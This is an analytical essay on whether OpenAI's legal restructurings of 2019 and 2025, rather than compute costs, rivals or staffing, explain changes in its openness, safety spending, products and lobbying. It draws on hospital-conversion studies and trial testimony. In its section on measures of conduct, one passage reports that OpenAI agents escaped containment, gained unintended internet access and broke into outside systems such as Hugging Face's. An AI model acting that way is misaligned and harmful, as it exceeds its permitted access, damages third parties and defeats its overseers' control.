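# What besides its corporate form explains how OpenAI changed

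## OpenAI's three transitions and the changes in conduct to be explained

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers and engineers founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Eleven years later, its business is a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit. It has about 4,500 staff, and investors valued it at $852 billion in the spring of 2026.

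OpenAI's conduct has also changed, meaning what it observably does: what it publishes, how it tests and releases models, what it spends on safety, what it sells and what it lobbies for. Many people attribute this to corporate form, which is the legal type of an organisation and the rules on who controls it, who may profit from it and what duties its directors owe. The suspicion is natural, since OpenAI promised to put humanity before profit and has twice rewritten its own rules on profit. But there are other possible causes. Over the same years, computing costs rose sharply, ChatGPT gained a huge audience, rivals caught up and the staff multiplied, while much of the leadership stayed.

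### The capped-profit company, March 2019

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, which took over most of the staff. OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and talent, but a nonprofit has no shares to sell. OpenAI (2019) called the hybrid a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return only up to a fixed multiple, which was 100 times their money for first-round investors. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected lower multiples in later rounds.

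The nonprofit's board kept control of the company. The company's primary fiduciary duty (its legal duty of loyalty) was to the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles for pursuing the mission. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this duty came first, even at the expense of their financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the company at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts.

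The 2019 change let private investors put money into OpenAI and profit from it, but gave them no power over the directors.

### Altman's removal and return, November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying it had lost confidence in him. He got his job back five days later, after pressure from staff and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Only one of the four directors who had voted him out, Adam D'Angelo, kept a seat.

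The legal form did not change in 2023. Before and after the dismissal, OpenAI was a capped-profit company under a nonprofit board, with the same duty to the Charter and the same board power to dismiss a chief executive, though different people now held that power. The 2019, 2023 and 2025 transitions should therefore not be treated as the same kind of change. If OpenAI behaved differently in early 2024, a new legal form cannot be the reason. The reason could be the new directors, or that everyone had just learned how little power the old directors had in practice.

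The episode did lead to a change in OpenAI's legal structure. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reported that Altman's removal and reappointment set off the company's effort to restructure. The board has also turned over almost completely. Of the eight directors OpenAI listed in March 2019, only Altman and D'Angelo are among the eleven on the board in late 2026, although several of the others had left before the crisis.

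### The recapitalisation, October 2025

OpenAI's first restructuring plan, set out in December 2024, went further than the changes it eventually made. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit would lose control of it. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan, said the nonprofit was intended to pursue separate philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety or security.

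OpenAI had to contend with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates, because both supervise charities. The Delaware office opened its review in October 2024. After prompting from both states, OpenAI conceded the central point in May 2025, announcing that the nonprofit would keep control of the for-profit arm, which would still become a PBC (OpenAI 2025). The transaction closed on 28 October 2025, with the for-profit arm becoming OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit becoming the OpenAI Foundation.

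The largest legal change was the removal of the caps on investors' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all owners, including the Foundation, now hold ordinary stock that grows in proportion with the company. Muppidi's *Who Will Own the New OpenAI, in One Chart* described the resulting returns for investors as theoretically limitless. The Foundation exchanged its claim to everything above the caps for a set fraction of the company. Whether that was a good trade depends on how big OpenAI gets. Under the old rules, the nonprofit would have received little from a modest success and nearly everything from an enormous one, whereas its shares now bring it about a quarter in either case. It also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later, which applies if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

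Directors' duties also changed. The capped-profit company put its duty to the Charter ahead of its duty to investors. A PBC's directors must consider both shareholders and the mission, but the two states insisted on an exception. On questions of safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

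The Foundation now controls the PBC through a special class of stock, the "Class N" shares. Under a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and can remove them, for as long as it holds these shares. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give them up. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell the business or, with narrow exceptions, to create other shares that carry a vote on directors. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a weakening of its rights.

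The Foundation's board also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and is only an observer on the PBC's board. The separation between the boards is still thin, because at closing every other Foundation director was also a director of the company that the Foundation is supposed to control. OpenAI committed to moving just one more of them off the company's board within a year.

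Musk, who had left the board in 2018, asked a court to reverse the restructuring. He lost in May 2026, when a jury found that he had waited too long to sue.

### Who owns OpenAI, and the listing that has not happened

| Holder | Share at closing, October 2025 | Share in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22.5% |
| Microsoft | about 27% | 23.3% |
| Current and former staff, other investors | 47% | 54.2% |

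New shares explain nearly all of the change in stakes. In a funding round that closed in the spring of 2026, investors committed $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. This bought them about a seventh of the company and shrank existing holders' stakes by about a seventh. Funding rounds before the recapitalisation had already diluted Microsoft's stake, which would otherwise have been 32.5 percent, according to figures in a joint statement by OpenAI and Microsoft.

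This kind of dilution does not weaken the Foundation's control, because the right to appoint directors comes with the Class N shares, whatever percentage of the company the Foundation owns. The Foundation is also wealthy despite the dilution. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of that wealth is in the one company it oversees.

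The obvious next step would be to sell shares to the public. In June 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had filed confidentially for a listing (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In September Altman ruled out going public in 2026, saying it would be "ill-advised" amid so much alarm about AI safety. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether apocalyptic fears about the future are easier to discuss than present concerns. As of early December 2026, OpenAI is still private.

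### Five measures of conduct

The claim that OpenAI has changed is too vague to test without narrower measures. The five used here have not all moved in the same way.

OpenAI originally intended to share its research and some of its patents, and in 2016 it released OpenAI Gym, a platform for researchers to run experiments in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). As of late 2026, it does not release its most capable models but sells access to them. It still publishes research, sometimes in large batches, such as the hundreds of papers on open problems in mathematics it released late in the year.

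Testing and pace of release are harder to quantify. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model for about nine months while it watched for misuse, and said it would rather merge with a like-minded organisation than enter a race that sacrificed safety. By December 2026 the series has reached GPT-6.2. The safety committee can stop a release, a power that no comparable body had in 2019. Containment has also failed publicly. In mid-2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, gained unintended internet access and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

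The resources OpenAI gives to safety have also changed. In March 2019 it had a staff of around 100, and safety was one of its three main areas of work, alongside capabilities and policy. Roughly half of its safety researchers left during 2024. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Taylor (2025) announced that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to health research and to "AI resilience", which covers technical work to reduce AI's risks. The Foundation's grants in 2025 totalled about $41 million. The share of its own staff and computing power that the company gives to safety is a better measure of its commitment to safety than the Foundation's gifts to outsiders.

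The contrast is starkest in commercial products. In March 2019 OpenAI had no commercial products and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. It now sells subscriptions, business licences, access for software developers and advertising, and ChatGPT is the fifth most visited website in the world. Annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a news item carried alongside EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

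The fifth measure is OpenAI's stance on regulation. In 2019 its policy staff's stated purpose was to ensure appropriate governance of advanced AI. In September 2026 Altman backed a call by Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, for AI companies to slow the development of ever more powerful models, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). A chief executive's public remarks are weak evidence of a company's stance. The company's requests to legislators to add or remove provisions in a particular bill count for more, and they may not match those remarks.

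### What a rival explanation must do

OpenAI's corporate form and conduct changed over the same years, but the timing by itself does little to prove that one caused the other. One reason is that a third factor, called a confounder, may have caused both. Suppose the price of computing power led OpenAI to admit investors and, separately, to sell products. The new legal form and the products would then appear together even if the form had no effect, and OpenAI would have sold products even if it had stayed a pure nonprofit.

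Suppose instead that OpenAI had to adopt the new form to afford computing power, and that the investors who came in through it then pushed for products. The form would then be a mediator, a step through which one cause produces its effect. It would not have started the process, but blocking it would have blocked the products. A timeline would show the same events in the same order in both accounts, even though the legal change affected the outcome only in this one.

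Any explanation that competes with corporate form must at least get the direction of a change right. Rising costs make it easy to predict that a laboratory will start selling things, but they are much less help in predicting whether its chief executive will call for a slowdown.

Timing is a stricter test, since a cause has to come before its effect. OpenAI launched its first commercial product, paid access to the language model GPT-3, in June 2020. That was fifteen months after it created the capped-profit company and more than five years before the recapitalisation, so the events of 2019 might explain the turn to products, but those of 2025 cannot. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a year before the board dismissed Altman.

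A factor can push in the right direction at the right time and still be far too small to explain a change, which is easy to overlook. OpenAI went from selling nothing to annualised revenue of about $50 billion in under eight years, and a factor that explains why it started selling products does not necessarily explain why it sold so much. Corporate form has to pass the same tests as the other explanations on each of the five measures separately, and the best explanation may not be the same for all five.

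## The case that corporate form explains the change

The fullest case for corporate form comes from people who tried to stop OpenAI from changing it. In April 2025 a group of lawyers, economists, AI researchers and campaigners asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block a plan that would end the nonprofit's control. The signatories of Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) included ten former OpenAI employees and the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart, Geoffrey Hinton and Joseph Stiglitz. One of the former employees, Nisan Stiennon, explained the urgency in a statement that NBC DFW quoted: "OpenAI may one day build technology that could get us all killed." The signatories accepted that a commercial company might in principle build AGI responsibly. But OpenAI had committed itself to a higher standard, and they thought its legal structure was what held it to that standard.

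### How a legal form could change decisions

The signatories expected OpenAI's decisions about AGI to depend on who could claim its profits, dismiss its managers and take its directors to court.

OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Once OpenAI could pay that sum, the investor would have nothing more to gain from its growth and no reason to want managers to take risks to pursue it. An ordinary shareholder's gains have no such limit. But 100 times is a very high cap, and an investor far below it wants growth as much as any shareholder does, so the caps can have done little to restrain OpenAI in its early years as a business.

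Power over managers matters at any level of profit. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit could instruct the company directly and replace its chief executive. In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive, so a chief executive who wants to keep the job has reason to please shareholders. Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, gives this power the most weight. In 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, a podcast episode from May 2025, she described control from inside the company as one of the nonprofit's most significant assets. She could accept the end of the profit caps if the nonprofit got enough in exchange and could still slow development, even with a minority of the shares.

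Corporate form also influences directors more subtly, by determining who can sue them. A charity's directors owe duties to the public, and an attorney general can enforce those duties in court. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must also weigh a public purpose, but only shareholders can sue over how they weigh it, and shareholders have little reason to sue a board for giving profit too much weight.

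Suppose a new model is ready, the safety staff want two more months of testing and a rival is about to launch. A board bound by a charity's mission can grant the delay even if it costs investors a great deal, while a board that answers to shareholders has to weigh that loss, and its lawyers will want a record showing that it did. The two boards can decide differently without a lawsuit or dismissal, because directors and managers act on what they expect to happen. This makes an effect of corporate form plausible but hard to observe.

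The signatories' own evidence fits this account badly. They argued that OpenAI did not deserve the benefit of the doubt, citing hurried safety tests, a broken promise to give 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on AGI safety, private lobbying against regulation that it publicly supported, and agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising it. All of this, if true, happened while a nonprofit controlled OpenAI and investors' returns were capped, so the loss of those safeguards cannot have caused it.

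Defenders of the argument could reply that the harm began in 2019, when OpenAI first let in investors who wanted a return, or that the board had the right powers on paper but lacked the means to use them. The signatories evidently saw this second weakness, since they asked the attorneys general to make sure the board had staff, a budget and regular information from management. But a board's staff and information are not part of its legal form, and two companies with identical charters could differ on both.

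### What investors and the attorneys general bargained for

Better evidence comes from what people with something at stake were prepared to do. In a court filing that the signatories quoted, OpenAI acknowledged that its capped profit interests were less familiar to investors than its competitors' shares. In the funding rounds of 2024 and 2025, investors insisted on terms that would free them from some of their funding commitments, or let them reclaim money they had already paid in, with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure. OpenAI said it needed conventional shares to attract capital and staff, and much of that need came from the cost of computing power.

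The signatories pointed out that OpenAI had never explained why simplifying its capital structure required removing the nonprofit's control. Removing that control proved unnecessary, since OpenAI lifted the caps but kept the nonprofit in control, and investors still put up the money. Investors seem to have cared most about removing the caps.

The attorneys general bargained over control and duties. Kathy Jennings of Delaware hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to examine the deal, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. Rob Bonta of California told Fortune (2025) that his office had won concessions to protect charitable assets and prioritise safety, and would not oppose the deal in court.

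Some of the less noticed concessions are practical. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company must give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A contract must give the safety committee the right to approve the company's safety and security actions. The company must report publicly on its mission every year, and its senior staff must be available to meet California's officials every quarter. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each.

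Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to the charitable mission. For example, the directors' duty to put the mission first does not extend to lobbying. Shareholders other than the Foundation can dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, although they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The company has adopted the Charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI and help it instead. But OpenAI left that promise out of the certificate of incorporation, where it would have been legally binding. The campaigners also worried that the Foundation, which is supposed to slow OpenAI down, has a financial reason to favour speed because its warrant pays only after a steep rise in the share price.

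Chan Loui at first doubted that the nonprofit would ever see any money from above the caps, but she took investors' hard push to remove them as evidence that they mattered. Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, found it odd to hear both that the caps did not matter and that it was very important to get rid of them. Altman had suggested that the caps made less sense now that several companies might build AGI.

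The inference is sound up to a point. Investors clearly expected the caps to affect how much money they could make. Their conditions are strong evidence that corporate form affects who gets paid, but much weaker evidence that it affects how long OpenAI tests a model. The more convincing link to conduct is indirect. If OpenAI had kept the caps, it might have had to return money that it was spending on computers and products.

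The attorneys general asked for terms much closer to conduct, but their persistence is harder to interpret because they have a legal duty to protect charitable assets whether or not doing so changes how a business behaves, and the original plan would have ended their own oversight of the company. OpenAI may also have conceded most readily where it expected the least inconvenience. A concession that visibly hurt it, such as a delayed release or a lower share price, would be stronger evidence. Investors put a very high value on OpenAI with the Foundation's powers in place, but they may have expected the Foundation never to use them. They may also have paid less than they would have for an OpenAI without a Foundation, but nobody can observe that price.

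Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The dismissal of Altman was arguably an attempt to do so, but it failed quickly, which supports Weissman's argument more than it weakens it. His argument also counts against blaming the restructuring for OpenAI's conduct, because if the nonprofit never restrained the company, weakening its control cannot have changed much.

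### Hospitals that changed form

Negotiations at one company can show what people expected a legal form to do, but the effects of changing form are easier to study across many organisations that have done it. American hospitals are the best-studied case, because nonprofit, for-profit and public hospitals treat similar patients in the same cities, and hundreds have changed from one form to another.

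In 2014, Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha published a study in the medical journal *JAMA* of 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010. They matched these with 631 similar hospitals that did not convert and compared how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences. The table gives their main results in percentage points, as Healio's *Converted for-profit hospitals improved revenues, not outcomes* (2014) reported them. Medicare is the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, and Medicaid is the one for people on low incomes.

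| Measure | Change, converted hospitals | Change, matched hospitals | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total profit margin | +2.2 | +0.4 | +1.8 (0.5 to 3.1) |
| Quality of care processes | +6.0 | +5.6 | +0.4 (−1.1 to 2.0) |
| Death rate, Medicare patients | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.2 (−0.5 to 0.2) |
| Share of patients on Medicaid | −0.2 | +0.4 | −0.6 (−2.0 to 0.8) |
| Share of Black patients | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 (−1.9 to 1.3) |

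Only the profit margin changed clearly. Jha told The Harvard Gazette (2014) that focusing on profit status was "a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care. That slightly overstates the evidence, because the interval for Medicaid patients is wide enough to include a fall of two percentage points, which would matter to them. Older studies, using data from the 1990s, generally linked conversion to higher mortality as well as higher margins, according to The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?*.

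*Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (Duggan, 2000) examines how different types of hospitals responded to the same financial incentive. In 1990 California began making extra payments to hospitals where poor patients accounted for at least 25 percent of costs. A typical hospital just below the threshold could gain $3 million in the following year by attracting a few more poor patients. The payments depended on how many days Medicaid patients stayed, so uninsured patients remained unprofitable.

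Duggan found that nonprofit hospitals responded to the extra payments no less than for-profit hospitals did, and spent no more of the money on care for the poor. This counts against the ideas that the ban on distributing profits makes nonprofits less interested in money and that their managers are more altruistic. Both kinds of private hospital took in the newly profitable Medicaid patients and kept avoiding the uninsured. The share of Medicaid patients in public hospitals fell from more than 42 percent to 29 percent in five years. For every $100 in extra payments, nonprofit hospitals added about $85 to their net worth and for-profit hospitals about $100, a gap that could be due to chance. Public hospitals gained nothing, because local governments cut their subsidies by the same amount.

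Ownership did matter in California, but the difference was between private and public hospitals. Their behavior depended on whether they could keep the money they earned. This supports the part of the argument from form that concerns claims on profits, but it casts doubt on the idea that a nonprofit will turn down profitable business. Duggan cautioned that hospitals are unusual nonprofits, with fewer donations and volunteers than most. OpenAI is unusual in the same way, since the roughly $130 million that donors gave it as a nonprofit is tiny compared with what it later raised from investors.

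Neither study isolates the effect of conversion, because hospitals do not convert at random. They often convert after years of poor finances, sometimes as a last resort before closing. Matching accounts only for the differences that researchers can measure. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* describes the same problem among nursing homes. Some quality measures fell after homes became for-profit, but homes that gave up for-profit status generally improved both before and after the change, and the new form cannot have caused the earlier improvement.

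*Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* (Herpfer, Lin and Maturana, 2024) uses state laws to separate the effect of a hospital's conversion from the effect of being in trouble. From the late 1990s, many states began to require approval for hospital conversions, often from the attorney general. These laws make conversion less likely for strong and weak hospitals alike, so the method works if they affect hospitals in no other way. The study covered 5,064 hospitals between 1991 and 2019, of which 509 converted.

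Herpfer and colleagues found that hospitals changed their behaviour after becoming for-profit. They spent less on emergency rooms, treated fewer Medicaid patients, cut back on social workers and performed more of the profitable kinds of surgery. Patient satisfaction fell, and emergency rooms at nearby nonprofit hospitals became busier. Yet profitability did not improve, because the converted hospitals paid more tax and received less public support.

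This conflicts with Joynt and colleagues on margins and partly on Medicaid patients, although the earlier study's wide confidence interval does not rule out a decline. On most other points, the two studies measured different things. Joynt and colleagues looked mainly at how well hospitals treated the patients they had. Herpfer and colleagues looked at which services hospitals chose to offer, and a hospital can drop unprofitable services without getting worse at the rest.

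Herpfer and colleagues also asked what had kept the nonprofit hospitals to their mission before they converted. Part of it was who sat on the board, since converted hospitals replaced doctors with business graduates. But much of it was tax law, since the services that hospitals cut were ones they had needed to provide to keep their federal tax exemption.

### From hospitals to an AI company

At OpenAI, the closest equivalent to an emergency room is work that costs a lot, earns little and mostly benefits outsiders, such as safety research that does not improve a product or publishing results that rivals can use. If the hospital findings carry over, a stronger profit motive should affect this work first. The growth of paid products is weaker evidence of such a motive, since the nonprofit hospitals in Duggan's study pursued profitable business about as eagerly as the others. The tax findings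 suggest that what outsiders can require also matters. California's memorandum gives the safety committee considerable powers, but it sets no minimum for spending on safety research.

The comparison has serious limits because OpenAI is one company with no matched controls. Joynt and colleagues studied hundreds of hospitals and still could not rule out modest effects in either direction. At a single company, an effect of similar size could not be distinguished from the effects of everything else that changed.

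Hospital conversions also tend to bring in a new owner. Among the converted hospitals that Herpfer and colleagues studied, 57 percent were independent beforehand but only 17 percent were afterwards. The rest belonged to larger groups, with new managers and policies. The type of owner can matter a great deal. Miller's *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity* described a study of 49 hospitals bought by private equity firms, which use investors' money and debt to buy businesses. Compared with 293 matched hospitals, their emergency departments had seven more deaths per 10,000 visits, a rise of 13 percent, and spent 18 percent less on salaries. OpenAI kept the same nonprofit parent in 2025, so if new owners account for much of what happens at hospitals, the same change of form should have less effect at OpenAI.

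Timing probably also biases the OpenAI case in the opposite direction from the hospital studies. Hospitals often convert when they are running out of money, so a conversion can get the blame for a decline that had already begun. OpenAI restructured while it was growing very fast, so its new form could get the credit, or the blame, for growth already under way. OpenAI was also not a pure nonprofit before the recapitalisation. A comparable hospital would be one that already had investors, stayed under the same charity and removed a cap on those investors' returns. None of these studies isolates the effect of such a change.

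## The rising cost of compute

OpenAI says it changed mainly because of the cost of compute, the computing power needed to train and run large AI models. It says it could never have paid for enough compute as a charity. On this view, that cost led to both its new legal forms and its new conduct, and OpenAI would have had to start selling products whatever its corporate form.

OpenAI (2024) made this argument most clearly in a post of 27 December 2024 explaining why its structure had to change. Larger models work better, but they cost more than donors can give. The rest of the money has to come from investors, who want a return, and a company cannot pay one without something to sell. OpenAI wrote that by 2020, to raise more capital, "we needed to demonstrate that our technology could generate revenue", so it built its first product. The same reasoning led to the restructuring. "We once again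 need to raise more capital than we'd imagined," OpenAI wrote, and investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", meaning that they wanted ordinary shares.

OpenAI published this while Delaware was reviewing its plan, so it had a strong incentive to present its past changes as necessary. Older emails and the sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit are better evidence of whether they were.

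### The debate of 2017 and 2018

In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later its chief scientist, told Musk that big clusters of machines were worth having but mattered less than the ideas of top people, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published two weeks before its post on restructuring. By June 2017 he had changed his mind. Researchers had learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of chips, so a large cluster could now run an experiment 100 times bigger in about the same time. Sutskever attributed 95 percent of progress to running big experiments quickly. He thought the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger.

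His requests were still modest. In July 2017 he wanted to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models, to 5,000. That would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had around 100,000. He thought building AGI might take less than $10 billion of hardware in total.

On 11 August 2017, an OpenAI program beat the world's best players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. That night Musk called the win "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. Sutskever testified in 2026 that it convinced the founders they would "need a big computer", and that they began discussing "lots of outlandish ideas" for getting one (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). The emails mention a merger with a chip start-up and a public sale of digital coins. Musk rejected the coin sale because it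 would damage OpenAI's credibility. He later proposed making OpenAI part of his car company, Tesla.

In the summer of 2017 the founders agreed to create a for-profit, but they fell out over who would control it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. In September he had a public benefit corporation registered, eight years before OpenAI became one. The others refused his terms, and he said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

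In January 2018 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote in an email that the people he had approached had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments. He also listed trying to remain a nonprofit as a way to keep the moral high ground. Musk left the board the following month. In December he told the others that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

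Nine days before that warning, Altman had told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively, so it was not about to run out when it announced the capped-profit company three months later. But Altman may have been counting on money he was already raising. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, testified that he learned in 2018 that OpenAI was seeking $500 million through a new capped-profit structure. The first round raised a little over $100 million.

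Scott's evidence also shows that OpenAI's commercial plans came before its 2019 legal structure, so that structure cannot have prompted OpenAI to pitch them to Microsoft. In March 2018, a year before OpenAI announced the capped-profit company, Scott wondered in an email whether its donors knew of the plans. He could not imagine that they had paid for an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for-profit thing on its back". He later testified that he had only been asking whether OpenAI was entitled to pursue such plans.

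OpenAI mostly wanted hardware from Microsoft. AM 870 The Answer's *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Scott describing "very capital-intensive projects like building giant data centers". Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. Within six months the two companies had built a supercomputer, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3, the model behind its first commercial product. For these two years, at least, investment led to more compute, a better model and a product worth selling.

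When the judge asked Sutskever whether OpenAI could have built powerful AI without substantial capital, he replied, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. He is a fairly good witness on this point because he helped remove Altman in 2023 and has been estranged from him since. But he also owns about $7 billion of OpenAI's shares, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Altman went further and testified that a for-profit was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

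Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the case ended without a ruling on its merits. After two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had missed a three-year time limit, and the judge agreed. The verdict therefore does not prove that OpenAI needed to become a business or that it betrayed a charity.

Musk's lawyers offered a simpler explanation, that the founders wanted to be rich. They confronted Brockman with a line from his 2017 journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and with his stake, now worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Government, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). A letter from September 2017 is more revealing because it deals with the negotiation itself. In it, Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that they had been wrong to let the prospect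 of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and that they had neglected the question of control as a result.

The founders could have wanted both the computers and the money. A for-profit company served either purpose, so the decision to create one is weak evidence of which mattered more. The published emails cannot settle the question either, since OpenAI selected and redacted them for use against Musk.

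### How much the bill grew

The sums in those emails now look tiny. The donation figures below come from OpenAI's posts, including its March 2024 account of the quarrel with Musk (OpenAI, 2024). The computing costs come from Brockman's testimony, reported in *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (Bloomberg Law, 2026), and Microsoft's investments are from Quartz (2026). The losses are from audited accounts that Zitron obtained (*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, 2026). The total for the 2026 funding round is from *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), and the plan to 2030 is from *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

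| Period | Item | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Donations announced | $1 billion |
| 2015 onwards | Cash donations received | $137 million |
| 2017 | Computing costs | about $30 million |
| 2019 | Microsoft's first investment | $1 billion |
| 2021 | Microsoft's second investment | $2 billion |
| 2023 | Microsoft's third investment | $10 billion |
| 2024 | Operating loss | $8.8 billion |
| 2025 | Operating loss | $20.9 billion |
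| 2026 | Funding round | $122 billion |
| 2026 | Computing costs, as forecast in May | $50 billion |
| 2026 to 2030 | Planned spending on compute and infrastructure | $856 billion |

OpenAI's annual computing bill grew nearly 1,700-fold in nine years, from $30 million to $50 billion, more than doubling each year on average. At the 2026 rate, all the cash donors ever gave OpenAI would pay for one day of computing, and the full $1 billion announced in 2015 would last about a week.

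Part of that bill comes from having products, so that part cannot explain why OpenAI started selling them. OpenAI had no customers in 2017. In 2025 it paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, of which $10.6 billion counted as research and development and $6 billion as the cost of services that brought in revenue. If the 2026 bill divides the same way, about $31 billion of it is for research, which would still be 1,000 times the whole bill for 2017.

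OpenAI's shortage of donations does not show that donors had reached their limit. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, and donors gave more than that, along with at least $100 million in credits and discounts from Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. OpenAI announced $1 billion because Musk thought a smaller number would sound hopeless, and he offered to cover whatever others did not. At the launch, OpenAI said that Musk would eventually give as much as $1 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. He stopped giving during a fight over control, and his own lawyer put his total at $38 million in closing arguments, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). More donations might have kept OpenAI going for longer at its 2018 size, but they could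 not have paid for the OpenAI that exists now, because no charity could count on $50 billion a year in gifts.

Even with investors' money, OpenAI has not closed the gap. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports operating losses of $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $10.9 billion in the third, which together about equal the operating loss for all of 2025. Zitron's larger figure for 2025, a net loss of $38.5 billion, includes a large accounting charge on investors' convertible interests and warrants. OpenAI now expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

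The forecasts also keep changing. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it was aiming for about $600 billion of compute by 2030, and by July a private presentation put compute and infrastructure at $856 billion. Stan cautions that the two figures may not cover the same things.

Most of the 2026 round came from three companies. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion each. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a partnership with Amazon and new computing capacity from Nvidia at the same time, so two of the largest investors are also suppliers. Amazon will pay $35 billion of its share only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone, a condition that bears directly on corporate form.

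### What Microsoft asked for in return

Microsoft's early support for OpenAI was close to charity. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the company provided discounted cloud computing but could not afford to continue "once the bill started going up", WIRED reported. Investing in a for-profit arm that might one day pay a return was easier to justify to shareholders.

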